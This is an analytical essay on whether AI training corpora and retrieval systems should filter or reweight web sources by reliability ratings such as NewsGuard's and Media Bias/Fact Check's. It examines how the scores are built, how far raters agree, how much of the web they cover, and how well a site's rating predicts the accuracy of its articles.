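# Should AI training and retrieval filter data by source reliability ratings?

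## What source ratings are and where an AI pipeline can use them

A source reliability rating is a score or label for how far people can rely on a website or publisher as a whole. Ratings may come from an organisation, a crowd of ordinary readers or an AI model. Two well-known raters are NewsGuard, whose journalists score news sites from 0 to 100, and Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades outlets for factual reporting and, separately, for political leaning. According to its *FAQ*, NewsGuard has rated more than 35,000 sources, and the customers for its data include AI companies.

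Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from web text during training, and many also search the web while they answer. At either stage, a developer could consult a list of source ratings and delete a poorly rated site's pages, give them less weight, label them with their source, or rank them lower in search results. "Filtering" strictly means only deletion, though it is easy to use the word for all four. These options differ a good deal in how much text they remove and how easily a developer can undo them.

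### From web page to training text

In January 2023 RT, the Russian state broadcaster formerly known as Russia Today, published an article claiming that the United States ran "biolabs" in Ukraine. In its stronger form, the claim is that these were bioweapons laboratories. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, points out that Ukraine does have biological research facilities, that the partner countries own and fund them according to an American statement at a UN meeting, and that admitting to a research facility is not admitting to a weapons programme. NewsGuard's *RT?* (2023), a press release from that December, lists the bioweapons claim among RT's falsehoods and gives rt.com 20 points out of 100. NewsGuard treats sources that score below 60 as unreliable.

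The rating could affect how the article is used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model. The developer assembles a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model picks up grammar, style and an enormous number of claims about the world. Nothing in this procedure checks whether those claims are true, so the model learns from false sentences just as it does from true ones. Later training on conversations and tasks shapes how the model answers, but much of what it can recall comes from pretraining.

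Let ℓ(d) be the model's prediction error on document d, and w(d) the number of times d appears in training. Pretraining adjusts the model to minimize the sum of w(d) × ℓ(d) over all documents. Filtering sets w(d) to zero for the documents it removes, while reweighting raises or lowers w(d). Labelling leaves w(d) unchanged but changes the prediction task, because the model is given the source's name before it predicts the text.

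The article first has to enter a crawl. Most open training corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of two to three billion web addresses roughly every month. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) explains that the crawler favours sites that are central in the web's network of links and limits how many pages it fetches from each host. No later filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched. The archive does little other selection by design. It leaves hate speech in, for example, so that researchers can study it (Mozilla Foundation, 2024). Common Crawl could in principle lower the page limit for every low-rated host, but this would affect everyone who uses the archive, including people who study propaganda. With no such restriction in place, the crawler picked up RT's biolabs article at least 17 times in 2023, according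 to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council.

Ratings could also be used in pretraining filters, which can already drop whole domains. *CuraWeb* (2026), a report on an English corpus, applies a blacklist of web addresses that cuts 41.4 billion documents to 39.1 billion. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, first applies a blocklist to 252.6 billion crawled documents. Both lists target spam and adult content, but adding a site such as rt.com would take only one line.

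That line would catch less than it seems to, because the same material also appears on other sites. The Alliance for Securing Democracy (2024), with two partner institutions, ran more than 1,500 RT articles from 2023 through a tool that matches text across websites, and described many routes by which RT's material reaches Western readers through other sites, including news aggregators. Those sites have their own ratings or none. Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, can make the problem worse. The Olmo 3 pipeline keeps only the most recently crawled copy of near-identical documents. If a blocklist has already removed the original from rt.com, a reposted copy survives under an address that doesn't identify RT as the source. NewsGuard carries a rating over when a publisher moves to a new domain, which helps with mirror sites but not with unrelated aggregators.

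If the article gets through filtering, its sampling weight determines how often the model trains on it. *Olmo 3* sorts its remaining 9.7 billion web documents into 24 topics, divides each topic into 20 "quality" tiers, and samples more heavily from the higher tiers. A developer could add source ratings to this scheme, for example by sampling pages from domains rated below 60 half as often as others. The developer could also put a page's web address, or a phrase such as "low reliability", before its text, which researchers call metadata conditioning. The hope is that the model learns the biolabs story as something RT publishes, separate from what it learns elsewhere.

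None of this seems to have stopped the RT article. DFRLab gave its opening sentence to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta that had not yet been trained for conversation, and the model produced the rest almost word for word. This is strong evidence that the text, or a copy of it, was in the training data, but it does not establish that a finished chatbot would assert the claim when asked. The model is also old, with knowledge that stops at December 2023. Nor does a site's presence in Common Crawl guarantee that a model will reproduce its text. The same test recovered no text from "Reliable Russian News", a site belonging to another Russian influence operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages.

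### From search index to cited answer

The second way a source can reach a model's answers is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system turns the user's question into a search query, fetches matching documents from an index, reorders them with a slower, more careful scoring step called reranking, and places the best few passages in the model's input with the question. The model then writes an answer using these passages as well as what it learned in training, usually with links. Retrieval does not change the model's weights, so the passages are not available in the next conversation unless the search finds them again.

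A developer can use ratings to decide which sites to include in a retrieval index. It can leave out rt.com, for example, and restore it the next day. DFRLab emphasizes that developers can also block a domain when a chatbot answers a question, but can remove text already absorbed in training only through a full and very expensive retraining. Later training may well make the chatbot less likely to repeat the text, but doesn't remove it from the model.

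Reranking is milder than a gate. The system might order its results by relevance + λ × rating, where λ sets how much relevance the developer will give up for a better-rated publisher. With a small λ, a better-rated page outranks the RT article only if it answers the question nearly as well. Reranking can promote only pages that exist, though, and DFRLab notes that there is little non-Russian reporting on the biolabs story. A subject like this, where unreliable pages dominate the results because few reliable ones exist, is called a data void.

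The developer can also pass the rating on to the model. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) studies fact-checking when retrieved documents contradict each other, and uses a language model to grade each media source as high, medium or low in credibility. With this approach, the RT article stays in the input with a warning attached.

The last place a developer can use ratings is the citation, the link that the user sees. The developer could require at least one source above the cut-off for every factual claim, or show the score beside the link. NewsGuard's browser extension already shows scores beside ordinary search results. In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) randomly encouraged some of their American participants to install it. Among the 968 whose browsing they could follow, they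 detected no average shift away from unreliable sites, though the people with the worst news diets did seem to improve somewhat. The experiment tested readers, so it doesn't show how a model would respond to the same label.

Researchers also use ratings at this stage to measure the credibility of cited sources. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) scored the domains that AI search engines cite and placed most of those engines between Bing and Google for credibility. However, citations give only a partial view. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found that popular chatbots rarely linked to the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin sites, while other studies had found leading models repeating the network's narratives up to 33 percent of the time. These findings can both be right, because a claim that a model absorbed in pretraining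 appears in the answer without a URL to rate.

### How a score adds up

NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* lists nine criteria, each worth a fixed number of points. An analyst judges the site on each criterion, asks the publisher for comment if the site seems to fail any, and sends the draft to editors. Each criterion is pass or fail, so a site that narrowly fails the heaviest one loses all 22 points. NewsGuard concedes that this can make scores less precise. The right-hand column shows the scheme applied to RT.

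| Criterion | Points | rt.com, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 | fail |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 | fail |
| Has effective practices for correcting errors | 12.5 | fail |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 | fail |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 | fail |
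| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 | pass |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 | pass |
| Reveals who is in charge, including conflicts of interest | 5 | pass |
| Names content creators, with contact or biographical details | 5 | fail |

The wording of the first criterion dates from April 2026. When NewsGuard assessed RT in 2023, the test was whether a site "repeatedly" published such content. The first five criteria concern credibility and are worth 75 points in total, and the last four concern transparency and are worth 25. All of RT's 20 points are for transparency, including 7.5 for disclosing its owner. However, in a survey reported in the press release that announced the score, 79% of Americans could not say that the Russian government controls RT.

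The scoring is odder near the cut-off of 60, where the five points for naming authors can decide whether a filter keeps or deletes every page on a domain. A site that publishes significant falsehoods and reports irresponsibly, but passes every other criterion, loses 22 and 18 points. That leaves it with exactly 60, which NewsGuard labels "Credible with Exceptions". If the site also leaves its authors unnamed, it drops to 55 and counts as unreliable.

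Failing all four transparency criteria is not enough to give a site a poor rating, because it still leaves 75 points. But a publisher that also issued no corrections and blurred news with opinion could score 50 without having printed anything false. NewsGuard itself calls it a weakness that an otherwise excellent outlet gets 95 instead of 100 when it withholds names because its journalists are in danger. Sites can also regain points with small changes. NewsGuard counts more than 2,000 sites that improved their practices after contact with its analysts. When the figure was about 500, Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, described the changes as sites adding some extra information to their pages.

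Missing ratings matter as much to AI developers as low ones. NewsGuard gives no score to satire sites or to platforms where users publish with little vetting. Aslett and colleagues list Wikipedia, a standard part of training corpora, in the second group, along with YouTube and Reddit. Coverage, the share of pages whose domain has a rating, varies enormously with the material. *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts* (Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2023) used a NewsGuard database of 6,860 English-language domains, 63% of them at or above the cut-off. The database covered between 20% and 60% of the links that members of the US Congress posted on Twitter, depending on the year. Politicians link to news a great deal, and coverage can be much lower elsewhere. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) matched links in posts on X against lists of low- and high-credibility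 publishers, and only about 2.2% of the records received a label. Anyone filtering a general web crawl therefore has to decide what to do with unrated pages, and for most of the corpus that decision will matter more than the ratings.

### Reliability, accuracy, leaning and style

A rating describes a publisher's habits, not whether the claims in a particular article are true. An RT report of a football match may well have the right score, and a newspaper with 100 points will sometimes get a name or a number wrong. Raters consider how often a publisher fails and how seriously. According to Nieman Lab, NewsGuard withdrew its finding that the Daily Mail's website ran deceptive headlines after weighing a few doubtful ones against the volume of stories the site publishes. Media Bias/Fact Check advises readers to check its "questionable" sources article by article. Developers still use the publisher's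 record because it is available when they have to decide whether to use a page. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* gives this reason for social media, where no verdict on a post's claim exists when the platform first recommends it. The same is true of most of the billions of pages in a crawl.

Reliability is also different from political leaning. In 2020 NewsGuard rated CNN and Fox News as reliable, and Daily Kos, on the left, and Gateway Pundit, on the right, as unreliable. Some raters publish a score for each. Ad Fontes Media's *RT Bias and Reliability* puts RT at 11.28 on a bias scale from −42 (left) to +42 (right), and at 28.92 on a reliability scale from 0 to 64, where scores above 36 are generally good. The two scores can still be correlated across many sites, so having two scales does not show whether the ratings favour one side.

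AI developers use the word "quality" for good prose, so it is the property most likely to be mistaken for reliability in their pipelines. The tiers in the *Olmo 3* pipeline come from a quality classifier, a small model that scores documents by how closely they resemble chosen reference texts. It learned from good examples (chatbot conversations, instruction-and-answer pairs and plain-language explanations from a question forum) and bad examples (a sample of ordinary web text). Nobody marked these texts as true or false, so a fluent, well-organised article about imaginary weapons laboratories could score higher than a clumsy but correct forum post.

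### The argument for filtering

The idea of favouring reliable text predates ChatGPT. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) proposed training models with more weight on textbooks, academic papers, legal texts and discussions among scientists, and less on unreliable content. They also suggested training on texts annotated for truthfulness and building systems that retrieve facts from reliable sources, though they noted that much of the problem then becomes how to build those sources. They did not test these proposals experimentally, and the proposals relied on kinds of text rather than scores for news sites. They also warned that political interests could capture any mechanism for judging truth.

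Ratings of whole domains look like an easy way to put part of that programme into practice, because people have already judged the sources and a computer can apply their ratings to billions of pages by matching addresses. The case for using them, whether by deletion or by one of the gentler means, depends on five premises, which the sections below test in turn.

1. **Raters agree.** Different raters, working separately, reach much the same verdict on the same domains. If they do not, the contents of the corpus depend on whose list the developer happened to license.
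2. **Ratings predict article accuracy.** Articles on high-rated domains are true more often than articles on low-rated ones, by enough to justify treating every page on a domain alike.
3. **Any political skew reflects real differences.** A political skew is a systematic gap between the ratings of left-leaning and right-leaning sources, whatever its cause. The premise allows for a gap, provided that the sources' own conduct accounts for it.
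4. **Using ratings makes models more truthful.** Truthfulness is how often a model's statements are true, as distinct from its fluency or its marks on general tests. Only experiments on models can support this premise; a finding about news sites, however solid, cannot stand in for one.
5. **Someone can legitimately choose the rater.** A few companies build models that more than a billion people use, and whoever picks the list shapes what those people read, mostly without their knowledge. Even an accurate list needs an answer to the question of who had the right to impose it.

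## Do different raters agree about the same sources?

Raters largely agree on which news sites are better than others, but much less on which are bad enough for a filter to remove.

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest comparison. It covers 11,520 domains and six sets of ratings, each put on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). NewsGuard had rated 8,178 of the domains, Media Bias/Fact Check 3,216 and Ad Fontes Media 283. The Iffy index, which lists only unreliable sites, included 1,388. Lasser and other researchers had compiled a list of 4,767 from existing blacklists and fact-checking sites. Eight professional fact-checkers had scored 60 sites by how much they trusted them.

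### A shared ranking

For each pair of raters, Lin and colleagues calculated the correlation between their scores for the sites both had rated. A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, with 1 meaning that the pairs of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 meaning that they show no straight-line trend. The results ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one rater's scores that a straight-line prediction from the other's would capture, which was about 74% for the most correlated pair and about 10% for the least. Lin and colleagues call this substantial agreement, which is a fair description of the highest correlations but too generous for the lowest.

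Some of these raters also borrow from each other. The Iffy index draws its sites from those that Media Bias/Fact Check rates low in credibility. Lasser's list, described in *Social media sharing by political elites* (2022), has Media Bias/Fact Check among its nine sources. Three of the six sets therefore rest partly on the same judgements, which raises the correlations. However, the correlations are also lowered because Iffy lists only bad sites, and Lin and colleagues gave every unlisted site a perfect score of 1. For example, whatdoesitmean.com has a 1 in the Iffy column, although the fact-checkers scored it at 0 and Media Bias/Fact Check scored it at 0.11.

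Lin and colleagues also wanted a single aggregate score for each domain. No rater had covered every site, so they filled the gaps by imputation, estimating missing scores from existing ones. For example, if sites that score badly with two other raters also tend to score badly with Ad Fontes, an algorithm can learn that pattern from the sites all three have rated and estimate scores for the sites Ad Fontes hasn't rated. Most of the completed table consists of such estimates. Ad Fontes had scored about 2.5% of the domains, and the fact-checkers about 0.5%.

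The aggregate rating is the first principal component of this table. Some raters had scored sites on more than one dimension, so each site has 16 scores, x₁ to x₁₆. The first principal component is the weighted sum a₁x₁ + … + a₁₆x₁₆, with the weights chosen to spread the sites out as widely as possible (the squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always give a wider spread). Its share of the total variance shows how well one number can stand in for all the columns. Lin and colleagues found a share of 68%, compared with 100% if every column were a copy of the others and about 6% if the 16 columns were unrelated and had equal spread.

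That figure somewhat overstates the raters' agreement. Several of the columns are averages or minimums of other columns, so they are bound to correlate. The algorithm also produced multiple completed tables, and Lin and colleagues kept the one in which the raters correlated best. The method did recover scores fairly well in simulations, and weighting the sites by their importance on the web hardly changed the correlations. Still, the raw correlations are better evidence of agreement, because they involve no guessed scores.

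The aggregate reflects political neutrality as well as reliability. It includes Media Bias/Fact Check's and Ad Fontes' judgments of how politically neutral each site is, so an accurate but openly partisan publisher loses points for its partisanship.

### One cut-off, different deletions

Correlation doesn't show whether one rater is stricter than another. If one rater scores every site 0.3 lower than another does, their scores still have a correlation of 1. But a developer with a cut-off of 0.60 would keep a site in the corpus if they used the generous rater's score of 0.85, and remove it if they used the strict rater's score of 0.55.

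Many researchers use NewsGuard's cut-off of 60 points, so Lin and colleagues applied the same threshold to the other sets of ratings. Of the sites the fact-checkers scored, 80% fell below 0.60, compared with 29% of Ad Fontes's. Part of this gap exists because the two rated different sites. Forty of the fact-checkers' 60 sites were hyperpartisan or published fake news, while Ad Fontes rated mostly reputable outlets. But the choice of sites can't explain the whole gap, because 48 of the fact-checkers' sites fell below the threshold, and these must have included at least eight of the 20 mainstream outlets on their list.

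Lin and colleagues printed the scores of 12 example sites, so raters can be compared on the same sites. The table shows four of these sites, and the last column counts how many of the 12 a filter at 0.60 would delete.

| Rater | Common Dreams | HuffPost | Fox News | Chicago Tribune | Deleted, of the examples with a score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | not published | not published | 0.57 | 0.92 | 3 of 5 |
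| Media Bias/Fact Check | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 6 of 12 |
| Ad Fontes Media | 0.60 | not rated | 0.61 | 0.90 | 4 of 10 |
| Fact-checkers | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 9 of 12 |
| Lasser's list | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 8 of 12 |
| Iffy index | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 4 of 12 |
| Aggregate rating | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 7 of 12 |

Raters can differ widely about the same source, as they do on Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Media Bias/Fact Check gave it 0.75, the same as the Washington Post, while the fact-checkers gave it 0.03, about the same as sites that invent stories. The disagreement is milder for HuffPost, which is well above the cut-off on Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings but would be deleted by a filter using the fact-checkers' ratings or Lasser's list. NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes gave Fox News almost identical scores, between 0.57 and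 0.61, but because of where the cut-off falls, a filter using either of the first two would delete it and one using Ad Fontes would keep it.

Every rater with a published score would keep the New York Times, the Washington Post and USA Today, and every one would delete Breitbart, Newsmax and Before It's News. These sites were chosen as illustrations, so the counts don't generalize to the whole web. They do suggest that switching raters would have little effect on whether a developer keeps the best and worst publishers, but would change which widely read outlets in the middle are kept.

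Using the aggregate doesn't remove the problem, because somebody still has to choose a threshold. Its scale runs from the worst site in the collection (Natural News, at 0) to the best (Reuters, at 1), so a score of 0.60 isn't equivalent to NewsGuard's standard of 60 points. A developer who used 0.60 as the cutoff anyway would remove MSNBC, which scores 0.59.

A small Italian comparison found the same pattern using each rater's own threshold. *A Structured Analysis of Journalistic Evaluations for News Source Reliability* (Pratelli and Petrocchi, 2022) compared ratings of 31 Italian outlets by NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, a nonprofit that scores the risk of a site carrying disinformation. The two raters reached the same verdict on 24 outlets, or 77%, but they would have agreed on about 61% by chance if each had failed the same number of outlets at random. NewsGuard failed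 four outlets, and the Index failed those four and seven more, so a filter built on the Index would delete nearly three times as many. Pratelli and Petrocchi, who had done the Index's Italian ratings themselves, traced the differences mainly to transparency, such as whether a site states its ownership and funding. They found this odd, and I agree, because two careful raters should usually reach the same answer on whether a site names its owner.

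### Stable scores, unstable labels

A developer also needs to know whether a rater's list stays stable over time. Lühring, Metzler and colleagues (2025), in *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*, examined successive versions of NewsGuard's database and found that its scores and coverage of news sources have been relatively stable since 2022. The analysis covered more than 11,000 sources in nine countries, according to *NewsGuard* (2025), a press release from the lead author's institute, the Complexity Science Hub. Individual scores rarely change, and when the average drops, it is usually because NewsGuard has added new sites with low scores.

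Even so, Lühring and colleagues warn against reducing the scores to two labels, "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy". A site that slips from 62 points to 57 barely affects an average, but with two labels, every link to it changes from trustworthy to untrustworthy. Fox News, which NewsGuard counted as reliable in 2020, had fallen below the cutoff by September 2022, with a score of 57. The slides for the group's conference talk, *Best Practices for Source-Based Research on News Trustworthiness* (2025), show that with two labels, the choice of database version can produce a spike in "untrustworthy" links from Republican politicians after 2020. With continuous scores, the results are stable across versions.

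The warning applies to training data because deleting sites below a cut-off also sorts them into two groups. A developer who downloaded NewsGuard's list in 2020 would have kept every Fox News page, and one who downloaded it in late 2022 would have dropped them all. Reweighting avoids this jump. If the developer samples pages in proportion to their site's score, a site with 61 points appears about 7% more often than one with 57, so a small disagreement between raters has only a small effect. Another option is to leave a gap between the labels. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025), a study of a social network, counts sites with 30 points or fewer as low in credibility and those above 60 as mainstream, and leaves the rest unlabelled.

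A single cut-off also affects countries differently. The average score is 77 in Germany and Austria, 71 in Italy and 65 in France, but 57 in the United States, so the average American source in the database falls just below the cut-off. The Complexity Science Hub attributes the low American average to the country's many small partisan sites that lack editorial practices and transparency.

### How Media Bias/Fact Check builds a rating

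Researchers often use Media Bias/Fact Check, partly because it is cheaper and easier to obtain than NewsGuard's licensed data. Its reviewers read at least ten headlines and five full stories from each source. According to the site's *Methodology*, they then give the source 0 to 10 penalty points in each of four weighted categories: failed fact checks (40%), sourcing (25%), transparency (25%) and one-sidedness (10%). In the site's example, penalties of 4, 6, 7 and 6 give a weighted total of 1.60 + 1.50 + 1.75 + 0.60 = 5.45, which counts as "mixed" factual reporting.

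The site also publishes a separate credibility rating, which uses stranger criteria. *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* (Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman and colleagues, July 2026) reproduces the scheme. A source gets up to 4 points for factual reporting, up to 3 for political balance, up to 2 for traffic and a bonus point for having existed for ten years. It loses 1 or 2 points if its country restricts the press. A total of 6 or more means "high credibility", 3 to 5 means "medium" and anything lower means "low".

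A site with "high" factual reporting gets 3 points. If reviewers place it in the political centre, it gets 3 more, and its total of 6 makes it "high credibility" even if it has hardly any readers. If it leans clearly left or right, it gets only 1 more, and its total of 4 makes it "medium". Heavy traffic would add 2 points and raise it to "high", though its reporting is no better. By the points alone, a centrist site with "mixed" factual reporting and heavy traffic also reaches 6. The deduction for press freedom applies equally to independent outlets and state broadcasters in a repressive country, though it has some logic, since censored newspapers can't report everything they know.

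Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues also object that the site gives no reasons for its weights and that its bins are uneven. "High" factual reporting covers penalties from 0.1 to 1.9, while "mostly factual" covers 2.0 to 4.4. Customers who download the data receive only the category, so they cannot tell a source at 2.1 from one at 4.3. The site rebuilt its scoring system in 2025, and most of the studies that rely on its ratings predate the change. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues describe the whole dataset as the opinions of one person, Dave Van Zandt, who owns the company, is not a journalist and makes the final decision on every rating. They cite the site's disclaimer that its method is "not a tested scientific method". They found the site in 372 research papers, and in their view none describes it adequately.

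Their objections are stronger against the credibility rating than against the factual one. One-sidedness can add at most 1 point out of 10 to the factual penalty, so an extremely partisan site with perfect marks elsewhere would still rate "high". A developer who used only the factual ratings would also avoid the points for traffic and press freedom. Media Bias/Fact Check's *About This Data*, updated in July 2026, gives totals of 3,160 sources with low credibility but only 1,365 with "low" or "very low" factual reporting. If two developers licensed this data and one filtered by credibility while the other filtered by factual reporting, the first could remove more than twice as many sources.

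The factual rating is also flawed because it doesn't account for how much a source publishes. Ten uncorrected failed fact checks in five years bring the maximum fact-check penalty, whether the publisher puts out hundreds of stories a day or one a week. An obscure site that no fact-checker has examined also starts with a clean record, unless Media Bias/Fact Check's own reviewers find a problem.

The company's closest thing to a reply is its current *Methodology* page, which now calls the ratings "structured human assessments" and says that no accepted scientific formula for measuring political bias exists. The page also rewords some definitions that the paper had criticized. Communism, for example, is now defined as common ownership of productive assets rather than full government ownership of industry. The weights and uneven bins have not changed. The page cites the count of 372 papers as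 evidence of how widely researchers use the site, but does not mention that the people who made the count want researchers to stop using it. On the criticism that one person controls the ratings, Media Bias/Fact Check's *We are proud to be 100% Independent and 100% Human-Driven* explains that named researchers, contractors and volunteers contribute evidence, while Van Zandt keeps final authority. Calling the ratings "one person's opinions" therefore goes a little too far, although he does have the final say on nearly 10,000 active sources.

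### Agreement and accuracy

If Media Bias/Fact Check's method is this loose, its close match with more careful raters needs explaining. Lin and colleagues suggest that raters agree because the differences in journalistic standards are real. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues reply that the match "is not a coincidence" because, in their view, all these raters start from the same conventional picture of which media are respectable and turn it into numbers.

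A correlation cannot decide between these explanations. Suppose that a rater's score for a site is q + s + e, where q is the site's true reliability, s is an error that all raters share and e is the rater's own error. If the three vary independently and the raters are equally noisy, the correlation between two of them is

r = (Var q + Var s) / (Var q + Var s + Var e),

where Var stands for variance. True reliability and shared error enter in exactly the same way, so a high r could come from either. Averaging many raters makes the individual errors cancel out and leaves s untouched. Lin and colleagues concede the point about their aggregate: it dilutes biases peculiar to one rater, but any bias present in all of them will show up in the combined scores.

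Both sides overreach a little. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues describe the raters as gauging the views of average people. This roughly fits Ad Fontes, whose panels combine analysts from the left, right and centre, but poorly describes NewsGuard, whose journalists apply nine published criteria. The paper also doesn't check whether articles on highly rated sites are true, and a badly designed procedure can still rank sites roughly correctly. Other researchers often treat agreement between raters as if it validated the ratings. *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (2025) justifies its use of Media Bias/Fact Check partly by the site's agreement with NewsGuard. Lasser, who worked on both the six-rater comparison and the NewsGuard study, cites the comparison as support for NewsGuard. Yet the slides on the NewsGuard study say that outsiders can neither reproduce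 nor validate NewsGuard's ratings.

These lists also draw on some of the same ratings, which makes matters worse. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores*, a second aggregate covering 24,118 domains, is not fully independent of the first, because it includes Ad Fontes and three Italian lists that had already gone into Lasser's. It averages whatever ratings exist for a site and imputes nothing. People also had to choose numbers for verbal labels, such as 0 for one list's "Red Flag" sites and 0.25 for its "High Risk" ones. Science Feedback advises users to work with five broad bands rather than individual scores, which seems sensible given how the scores are produced.

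Raters' shared assumptions are least worrying for the lowest-rated sites, which publish made-up stories that anyone can check. They matter more for publishers such as Common Dreams, where a rater has to weigh partisanship, sourcing and style. We can only tell whether the raters are right by comparing their ratings with the accuracy of actual articles.

### The unrated web

These findings apply only to sites that somebody has rated. Coverage of news sites is good, although most of the web is not news. Lühring and colleagues checked the United States, Britain and Germany by hand and found that NewsGuard's database missed almost no news site with substantial traffic.

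*CrediBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents monthly maps of the web built from Common Crawl. The three maps it analyses each contain 45 to 51 million domains, even after sites with very few links were removed. The 11,520 domains in Lin and colleagues' aggregate amount to about one in 4,000 of these. The share of pages with ratings must be higher, because a newspaper publishes far more pages than a typical website, but most of a general crawl would still have no ratings for a filter to use.

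The gap in ratings is also visible in search results. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran thousands of real queries through Google in 243 countries. They could match 20.8% of ordinary results and 18.7% of the references in Google's AI-written answers to Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. Most of the unrated ordinary results came from popular sites. Domains on a list of the million most popular supplied 78.8% of ordinary results, so at least 58% of ordinary results came from listed domains with no rating. People search for products, computer code and general knowledge, and news raters have little reason to rate sites on those subjects. Coverage was also low for social media posts in the Bluesky study, where NewsGuard's ratings covered 16% of the posts that contained a link.

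A model could predict the missing scores. Kondrup and colleagues trained one on the text of rated sites and the links between them, using Lin and colleagues' aggregate as the correct answer. Its average error was 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.167 for guessing the mean every time, and its worst errors exceeded 0.5. That may be accurate enough for gentle reweighting, but not for deleting every site below a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.60, an error of 0.1 could change the outcome for any site between 0.50 and 0.70. The predictions also inherit any errors the original raters share. Kondrup and colleagues also asked GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, to rate sites from the domain name alone. It did barely better than guessing the mean and declined to rate at least a fifth of the sites.

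Larger lists exist, but they don't measure whether a site publishes accurate information. Kondrup and colleagues also assembled labels for 662,575 domains, nearly all from collections meant for spotting phishing, in which a fake site tricks visitors into handing over passwords. A site can be honest about its identity and still publish false claims about vaccines. A model trained only on the misinformation labels was right 47% of the time when tested on the whole mixture, slightly worse than a coin toss.

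Existing datasets differ on what a missing rating means. Lin and colleagues gave sites missing from the Iffy index a perfect score, which suited their calculation but would be a poor rule for a filter. Users of *CRED-1* (2026), a dataset of domains with known credibility problems, are instead instructed to treat an unlisted site as unknown, not as reliable. In a search system with coverage like that in Aral and colleagues' study, about four-fifths of the results would be unrated, and a filter would either keep them without a reliability check or remove them.

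## Does a site's rating predict whether an article is accurate?

A site's rating predicts how accurate its articles are on average, but it is a poor guide to any single article. In a New York University sample, professional fact-checkers found 39% of popular articles from low-quality sites false or misleading, compared with under 2% from mainstream sites. Most of the articles from low-quality sites were still not found false or misleading, and a filter that deletes whole domains would remove those too.

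### From a publisher's record to one article

A publisher's record probably carries over to its articles, because they share editors, a corrections policy and an owner. A newsroom that let one invented story through will probably let through another. But a site can get a low rating even if most of its stories are true. A site that invented one in five of its stories would surely fail NewsGuard's most heavily weighted criterion, even if the rest were accurate.

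Suppose a corpus has 10,000 news articles. Low-rated sites published 2,000 of them, of which 600 (30%) are false, and high-rated sites published 8,000, of which 160 (2%) are false. A filter that deletes the low-rated sites removes 600 of the 760 false articles and lowers the false share of the corpus from 7.6% to 2%. But it also deletes 1,400 accurate articles, 70% of everything it removes.

The result depends heavily on the two error rates. Each row below keeps the same 2,000 and 8,000 articles.

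| False on low-rated sites | False on high-rated sites | False articles removed | Accurate share of removed articles | False share of remaining articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 600 of 760 (79%) | 70% | 2% |
| 60% | 2% | 1,200 of 1,360 (88%) | 40% | 2% |
| 10% | 2% | 200 of 360 (56%) | 90% | 2% |
| 30% | 10% | 600 of 1,400 (43%) | 70% | 10% |

In general, let s be the share of articles that come from low-rated sites, p the share of those that are false, and q the share of high-rated sites' articles that are false. The filter then removes this fraction of all false articles:

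sp / (sp + (1 − s)q)

The accurate share of the articles the filter removes is 1 − p, so it doesn't fall when high-rated sites become more accurate. The formula also shows why the size of the low-rated group matters. If low-rated sites supplied only 2% of the articles, with the error rates in the table's first row, the filter would remove 60 false articles and leave 196 in place.

### What fact-checkers found

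Measuring p and q requires checking articles that weren't picked for being false. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues did this for *An Ecologically and Externally Valid Approach to Assessing Belief in Popular Misinformation*, on 31 days between November 2019 and February 2020. Each day they took the most popular article of the previous 24 hours from each of five groups of sites. Three groups contained low-quality sites from an earlier academic list, which the researchers sorted into liberal, conservative and no clear leaning. The other two groups contained widely read mainstream sites, with liberal sites in one and conservative sites in the other.

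Six professional fact-checkers from national news organisations then judged the central claim of each article as true, false or misleading, or impossible to determine. Usually five of them judged each article, and the most common verdict was used. They worked within a day of the article's selection, so they could rarely look up an existing fact-check. The study mainly tested whether ordinary readers would believe the articles, but its supplement lists the verdict for all 155.

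| Group of sites | False or misleading | True | No settled verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-quality, liberal | 6 | 17 | 8 |
| Low-quality, conservative | 20 | 8 | 3 |
| Low-quality, no clear leaning | 10 | 17 | 4 |
| Mainstream, liberal | 0 | 31 | 0 |
| Mainstream, conservative | 1 | 29 | 1 |

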